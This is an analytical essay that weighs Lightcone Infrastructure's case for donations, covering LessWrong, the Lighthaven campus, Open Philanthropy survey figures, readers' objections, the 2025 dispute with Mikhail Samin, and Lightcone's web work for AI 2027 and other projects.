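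He similarly feared that by making the LessWrong forum look much more respectable, he had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. Influential people were asking him to delete posts or threaten their authors. The posts argued that OpenAI didn't take alignment very seriously, that gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) were a good way to fight malaria, and that work on raising human intelligence was worthwhile. None of those who complained had first left a comment arguing against the posts. Habryka thought people would have discussed most of these ideas openly on LessWrong seven years earlier.

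He was unhappy with alignment research too. Much of it looked to him like ordinary work on making AI more capable, and he thought researchers had an obvious motive to call it alignment as well, since that label won them credit with effective altruists. He thought others were working mainly to make the field look legitimate. Several people he had once thought promising told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he admitted he didn't know whether their work had improved.

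Habryka also wrote that some of his criticism might just reflect the familiar feeling of being alienated by a social circle that had become more professional. People who feel this way are often attached to habits that no longer suit their surroundings, and they come up with "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the old days. He had noticed that he felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone in alignment should have advanced machine-learning skills, and he disliked how effective altruism's recruitment had displaced rationalists in the Bay Area.

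This is a good reason to discount his complaints about status and newcomers, which a longtime member of any growing group might make. It is a weaker reason to discount what he wrote about the labs, because whether RLHF brought money into AI doesn't depend on how Habryka felt about social life in Berkeley. He could also name the subjects of the requests to delete posts, so that complaint rests on more than his mood.

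### What changed afterwards

Early in 2025 a reader asked why, if the offices might have done harm, Lightcone was now raising money for Lighthaven, which looked like a more luxurious version of the same thing. Habryka replied that Lighthaven mostly hosts programmes and events, and that it charges most of its users, which makes relationships "a lot less weird and sycophantic". More than 100 people had a permanent place at the offices, but only 10 to 20 did at Lighthaven, including Lightcone's staff, and he felt good about supporting all of them. He also thought Lighthaven was more selective about whom it supported and more open to people from other communities. Pace added that they had never stopped believing in physical spaces, but had come to regret the ecosystem they had first invested in.

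These differences address the complaints about hierarchy and flattery better than the complaint about the labs. A training programme can send its graduates to OpenAI or Anthropic just as easily whether it pays for its rooms or gets them free, and MATS was one of Lighthaven's main customers. To avoid helping the labs, Habryka therefore relies mostly on his own judgement about which programmes to host.

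He also moved further from effective altruism. When he left the EA Forum, he wrote that he felt increasingly disconnected from the community and had been trying to distance himself further from it. He thanked the people he had talked to there and urged the forum's team to separate from the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought the team needed only 3% of the Centre's budget. The break wasn't complete, since Lightcone accepted money from the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2025.

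Habryka seems to have changed his mind about using AI for alignment research. In October 2022 he saw no way to make it very useful. Two years later he wanted to build AI tools for this research himself, and he thought much of the remaining hope lay in making good use of existing AI systems.

The debate about slowing AI down has changed even more. In the same October message, Habryka wrote that the community should probably try to delay AI, even if that meant conflict with the companies building it, but that effective altruists and alignment researchers found it very hard even to consider the idea. That December, the researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on LessWrong, the forum Habryka feared he had made too respectable for such ideas. In a testimonial quoted in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the LessWrong writer Eli Tyre says that Grace's essay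 went against the prevailing view and helped change it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that labs should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. In January 2023 Pace had complained that Amodei had barely explained his views on alignment and seemed, from a distance, disastrously optimistic about it. Habryka's belief that warnings mostly make people race now looks too simple, because the leaders of all three labs he wished didn't exist have asked for limits on the race, though only after years of racing.

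## How strong is the case that Lightcone did more good than harm?

For Lightcone to be as cost-effective as Habryka believes, it has to achieve a lot for its money, and what it achieves has to be good. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* mostly gives evidence of how much Lightcone achieves, and less evidence that the results are good. The second kind matters because Habryka also thinks the wider community may do as much harm as good. If the community does more harm than good, an organisation that is unusually effective at helping it makes matters worse.

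### Two surveys by Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, then one of Lightcone's main funders, surveyed people it thought were doing promising work in areas such as AI safety. It asked what had helped them enter the field or work better. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy weighted survey respondents by how much good it expected their work to do, then compared each organisation's impact score with its budget. A point of impact cost $46 at LessWrong and $88 at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It cost $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum, and $273 at CFAR. Only SPARC, a summer programme for talented teenagers, had a lower figure than LessWrong, at $9, but volunteers do most of its work and the figure leaves out the value of their time.

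This is the strongest number in the post because a funder collected the data for its own decisions, years before Lightcone had to appeal to the public. The ranking is incomplete, though, because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka left out one that had ranked below LessWrong, at that organisation's request.

For 2023, Open Philanthropy shared only the number of times respondents put each item in their top four, rounded to the nearest five. Habryka divided these counts by his rough estimates of the budgets from 2020 to early 2023. His result for 80,000 Hours implies a period of about 3.25 years, but his results for Lightcone and the university groups don't fit that period, so the last column shows recalculated figures.

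| Project | Mentions | Budget, $M a year | Mentions per $1M, Habryka | Mentions per $1M, over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Habryka slightly understated the case for Lightcone, but its lead would still disappear if it had spent 15% more than he estimated. His method also double-counts anyone who named both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. He calls the exercise "definitely an abuse of numbers" and concludes only that Lightcone is competitive with the best projects by this narrow method, which seems right.

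Neither survey provided much evidence about harm. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, broadly defended the methods but said they don't really take negative effects into account. The surveys included questions about negative effects, but respondents were in the field partly because something had helped them get there. People whom LessWrong had put off AI safety, or had led to jobs making AI more powerful, were unlikely to be invited.

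The 2023 survey also probably credits Lightcone for the Lightcone Offices, which Habryka later closed for fear of doing harm. Of Lightcone's 55 mentions, 15 were for things other than LessWrong, and the offices were its biggest other project at the time. The closure announcement, reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, described "a clean break" from which to renegotiate Lightcone's relationship with effective altruism. The offices may well have helped the respondents, but Habryka was worried about the overall effect of that help.

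### What Lighthaven is worth to its customers

The estimate for Lighthaven starts from how Lightcone set its prices. Lightcone asked organisations it already knew for the most they would pay before choosing their next best venue. It then worked out the extra cost of hosting the event (its marginal cost) and charged a price halfway between the two. On average, customers valued an event at twice its marginal cost. For example, an event that cost $100,000 to host would be worth $200,000 to the customer, who would pay $150,000, making the value 1.33 times the revenue.

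Habryka applied this ratio to all of Lighthaven's events. With $2.8M of expected revenue, customers would get about $3.7M of value. He concludes that Lighthaven is worth funding if it costs less than that and you think its customers are worth funding.

The ratio could understate Lighthaven's value, because customers who gave lower estimates were charged less, and many raised their estimates after the event. It could also overstate the value, because it comes only from organisations with existing ties to Lightcone and shrinks when Lightcone bargains harder, since the same value then brings in more revenue. Lighthaven failed Habryka's test in 2024, when the campus was out of use for a good part of the year and $1.8M of revenue implies $2.4M of value, against $2.6M of costs. It passed in 2025, with about $4.3M of value against $3.6M of costs.

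All of this depends on the condition about the customers. The amount an organisation will pay shows how much it wants the venue, but a training programme would pay the same whether its graduates went on to make AI safer or more powerful.

### What readers get from LessWrong

Between 2017 and 2024, people added roughly 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments to LessWrong, about 100 million words. Habryka doesn't claim that they would otherwise have written nothing, and he treats traffic only as a sign that the site is active. He estimates that advertising on the site would bring in about $40,000 a year, while buying the same attention through adverts would cost between $4M and $40M. These estimates differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so they are of little use to a donor, and they measure the price of attention, not its effect on readers.

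The researchers' testimonials are more useful because they describe how the forum helped. Habryka writes that learning alignment from public material in 2017 was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours, and that by 2020 many people could do it in 20 to 30. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said that a 2018 guide to Paul Christiano's research was a major reason he came to work on it. Habryka picked these examples, and he surely can't know that "the vast majority" of such work would have gone unpublished without the forum. But Christiano had his own blog and still published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum.

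Habryka is less sure that LessWrong makes its readers saner. As a proxy, he asks whether the site noticed important things early, and lists AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the replication crisis in science, COVID and prediction markets. He also ran a simulated portfolio that acted on popular investment advice from the comments. It gained 80% in a year, but then he forgot about some options, let them expire and lost most of it. His list has no misses, which makes it hard to judge. A year later he named some misses, including the views that neural networks weren't promising and that politics could be ignored. The first is hard to reconcile with the credit he had given the site for its early interest in deep learning.

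### The leaders of the AI labs

Habryka expects most of LessWrong's impact to come from a very small number of decision-makers who learn something crucial. As his main evidence that such people read the site, he says its ideas have "clearly" and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of five big AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI.

A footnote in the post gives the details. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster and credits Yudkowsky for his work on AGI. His co-founder Demis Hassabis often refers to ideas from the site. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a CFAR workshop with Habryka in 2015. Elon Musk of xAI has read some of LessWrong and took a lot from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew on the site. A substantial fraction of Anthropic's leaders read or write for LessWrong. Habryka names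 nobody at Meta, which is presumably the exception.

Much of this happened before Lightcone could have influenced it. Legg and Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI was founded in 2015, two years before Habryka took over the forum. Anthropic (2021) and xAI (2023) were founded after he took over, but Musk was already publicly recommending *Superintelligence* in 2014. The footnote is good evidence that LessWrong's ideas mattered, but weaker evidence about what Lightcone's donors have paid for.

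The larger question is whether this influence was good. The post presents it as impact, but Habryka had earlier feared that warnings about AGI mostly made people keen to build it. Legg fits that account well, since he took Yudkowsky's ideas seriously and then helped start one of the labs that Habryka wished didn't exist. Legg is Habryka's best example of LessWrong's influence, but by Habryka's own reasoning that influence may have been harmful.

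To count it as a benefit, he would have to show that these people run their companies more safely than whoever would otherwise be in charge. In 2026, several of them called for limits on the race, which is some evidence that they do. But nobody knows what leaders who had never heard of LessWrong would have done, or how soon they would have reached the same point.

Habryka's examples from government are easier to count as good, but they show less influence. Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research agency ARIA, said on a podcast that people he met in China before an AI summit worried about much the same risks as a LessWrong post would list, though he added that he didn't know how much of this was causal. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe. Habryka traces the term to LessWrong comments. The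 vocabulary has clearly spread, but neither example shows that an official decided anything differently.

### What readers objected to

The harshest critic in the comments, Czynski, would happily have recommended donating to Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did any good. Czynski thought the post treated a large volume of writing as good in itself, when much of it might otherwise have appeared on other blogs, where more people would have seen it. Czynski also thought the forum's design encouraged groupthink. Because some users' votes count for more and authors can moderate comments on their own posts, Czynski expected dissent to seem rude and disappear.

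Someone with ties to the Lightcone team tested the claim about blogs by counting comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's. In early 2017, before the new LessWrong opened, 21 posts drew 284 comments there, a median of 5 per post. In 2020, a series of 17 posts drew 259 comments on the blog, a median of 17 per post, and more than that on LessWrong. The forum therefore more than doubled the discussion of those posts without reducing comments on the blog.

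The count is a fair test of one blog, but Mowshowitz is unusually prolific, and the count can't include blogs that people gave up or never started. It also doesn't measure groupthink. Czynski replied that blogs got fewer but better comments. Another reader defended the forum as the one place where people who disagree about AI engage with each other in depth, and thought keeping discussion pleasant made this possible. Habryka's view is fairly close to Czynski's here, since he worried in 2022 that making LessWrong respectable had narrowed what people felt able to say.

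Other readers accepted that LessWrong was valuable but doubted that more money would make it more so. One, who suspected that new features might make the site worse, saw little use in an AI editor or AI tutors and thought the pages were getting busier. Habryka posted screenshots taken a year apart to show that the pages had become cleaner. He also argued that a recent redesign of short posts had worked, because close to 40% of his favourite writing on the site now appeared in them. Rose thought the value of extra spending probably fell off faster at LessWrong than at many other organisations, perhaps by three to ten times, because users write most of the content for free. If so, the averages above overstate what extra money would achieve, because they cover Lightcone's whole budget. In 2024, though, donors were mostly deciding whether Lightcone would survive, and the average is a reasonable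 guide for that decision.

Readers who wanted to fund the LessWrong forum and the campus separately disagreed about which one deserved the money. Czynski preferred the campus, while others cared only about the forum and feared that a bad year for the hotel would make the forum fail. Habryka has since said that earmarking would change very little, because Lightcone could move its other money elsewhere as long as donors gave less for LessWrong than it already planned to spend there.

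One member of a couple who gave $10,000 wrote that the future might depend on whether powerful people take AI risk seriously at the crucial moment, and that this might depend on who had been warning them. If they associate the idea with "nerdy weirdos" instead of esteemed professors, LessWrong could have done more harm than good. The donor could also imagine that the professors had got their arguments from LessWrong, or that sound arguments matter more than status. Unable to settle this, the donor relied on what was easier to see, such as Lightcone's honesty and the quality of discussion on the site. That is a sensible way to choose a charity, but it leaves open whether LessWrong has done more good than harm.

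### The dispute of November 2025

A year later, Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argued in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) that Lightcone was not a good place to donate. He published his criticism while taking part in Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency that Lightcone was running at Lighthaven.

One of Samin's complaints was that Lighthaven had hosted a conference where Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke. When Samin asked about this, Habryka said that Lightcone would even rent the campus to AI labs that wanted to recruit people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin compared this policy to an ordinary Marriott's. He knew donors who regretted their gifts when they heard about it, because they had thought they were supporting a place that helped humanity survive.

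Habryka answered that the extra charge could be three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, so that the labs would lose more than they gained. A commenter pointed out that a lab that agreed to the price would presumably expect to gain more than it lost. Habryka also defended inviting Altman, saying he wants Lighthaven to bring together people he thinks are harming the world. One reader replied that Altman manipulates people and does not belong in a setting where most guests assume good faith. Another was glad Altman had visited and thought the safety community should keep some ties to OpenAI.

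Habryka had closed Lightcone's offices partly because they led people to jobs at AI labs, and now he was willing to help the labs recruit if they paid enough. The payment makes up for the harm only if Lightcone does at least as much good with the money, which his critics doubt.

Samin's other main charge was that people couldn't safely confide in Habryka. Samin had told him about the plans of a third party whom Habryka distrusted, hoping the two would work together. He later messaged Habryka asking him not to act on the information for any other purpose. A week later Habryka replied, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He said he wouldn't make the information public but would take it into account in his own plans, and that he had already told some people.

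Habryka said the post misrepresented him badly. As he understood it, Samin wanted him never to use the information against the third party, which is much harder to promise than secrecy, and had asked only after telling him. He said he usually keeps a secret if he would have agreed to beforehand, and that he did treat this information as sensitive. Samin acknowledged that Habryka hadn't harmed the third party. Several commenters were puzzled that Samin had taken his standards partly from the characters in *planecrash*, a long work of fiction by Yudkowsky that Habryka hadn't read.

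The reply was rude, but the episode is weak evidence about Lightcone's effect on the world. It does give people a reason to agree on terms before telling Habryka a secret. One commenter became slightly warier of talking in front of him. Another, who had been in conflict with him several times, called him safe to work with and took it as a sign of good faith that Samin felt able to publish while staying at Habryka's venue. Samin later added that Lightcone had banned him from Lighthaven and put him on a list that it shares with event organisers.

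Samin also thought LessWrong should cost far less to run. Habryka estimated that even a skeleton crew would cost at least about $300,000 a year. In 2024 he had estimated that the four or so people working on the site cost $800,000 and its servers $120,000, so most of the cost comes from choosing to develop and moderate it actively.

### What Lightcone did in 2025

By Habryka's figures, 2025 was LessWrong's busiest year. Google Analytics recorded 4.2 million users, almost twice as many as the year before, and about 65% more visits and page views. He thinks AI agents browsing the web roughly doubled these increases. Moderators also had more work, because submissions more than tripled and many broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The team rebuilt its moderation tools, which cut the time moderation took by about 40%, and spent about eight staff-months reworking the site's code.

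Inkhaven was the first clear sign that Lighthaven could improve LessWrong. Its 41 residents had to publish something every day in November. They wrote 212 of the forum's 748 posts that month and 11 of its 20 most popular, and their posts averaged 50 points from readers' votes, compared with 28 for everyone else's. Those votes can't be used to rebut Czynski's complaint about groupthink, but one reader thought the residents had made the forum's subjects broader and less predictable.

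Lightcone reached its widest audience through other people's writing. In an appeal for donations, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* credited Lightcone with designing the websites for *AI 2027*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win back voters.

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about AI overtaking people within a few years, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures team with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Its site had about 10 million page views that year, and Habryka estimates that articles and videos about it reached around 100 million people. The US vice president read it. Habryka says Lightcone deserves about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, though the AI Futures team's estimate is closer to 15%.

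The difference affects Habryka's estimate of what the work was worth. People spent about 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* site, more than the 579,000 that 80,000 Hours reported for its material. Since 80,000 Hours spends about $15M a year, Habryka reasons that *AI 2027* was worth at least that much, and that Lightcone's 30% share would justify its budget two or three times over. A 15% share would justify the budget about once. The comparison is also partly circular, because a large portion of the 80,000 Hours total came from a video about *AI 2027*.

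Habryka guesses that all this attention did good, but he says that's "certainly not obvious". He agrees with critics that the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short, and he finds its happier ending, in which people suddenly manage to align a superintelligence, "hilariously over-optimistic". A member of his team wasn't sure the project was good overall, but had more hope for the sequel, which Lightcone Infrastructure says is coming soon.

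Lightcone built the website and helped with the marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Habryka claims only about 7% of the credit but thinks the book makes more of the points he cares about. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, despite a cover he had tried and failed to get the publisher to change.

*Deciding to Win* brought back the worry about awkward messengers. Lightcone built its site in a week, with about three all-nighters, and Habryka claims roughly 35% of the credit. The authors asked him to print a disclaimer saying that they had hired Lightcone only for its skill and did not endorse its other activities or philosophy. The donor who gave $100,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025 noticed that the site thanked many people but not Lightcone, and called it a fragile strategy to help a coalition that wouldn't name Lightcone. He also doubted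 the effort to wake up the public, arguing that the AI companies would do that anyway and that the community still had too few good ideas to offer once people were listening.
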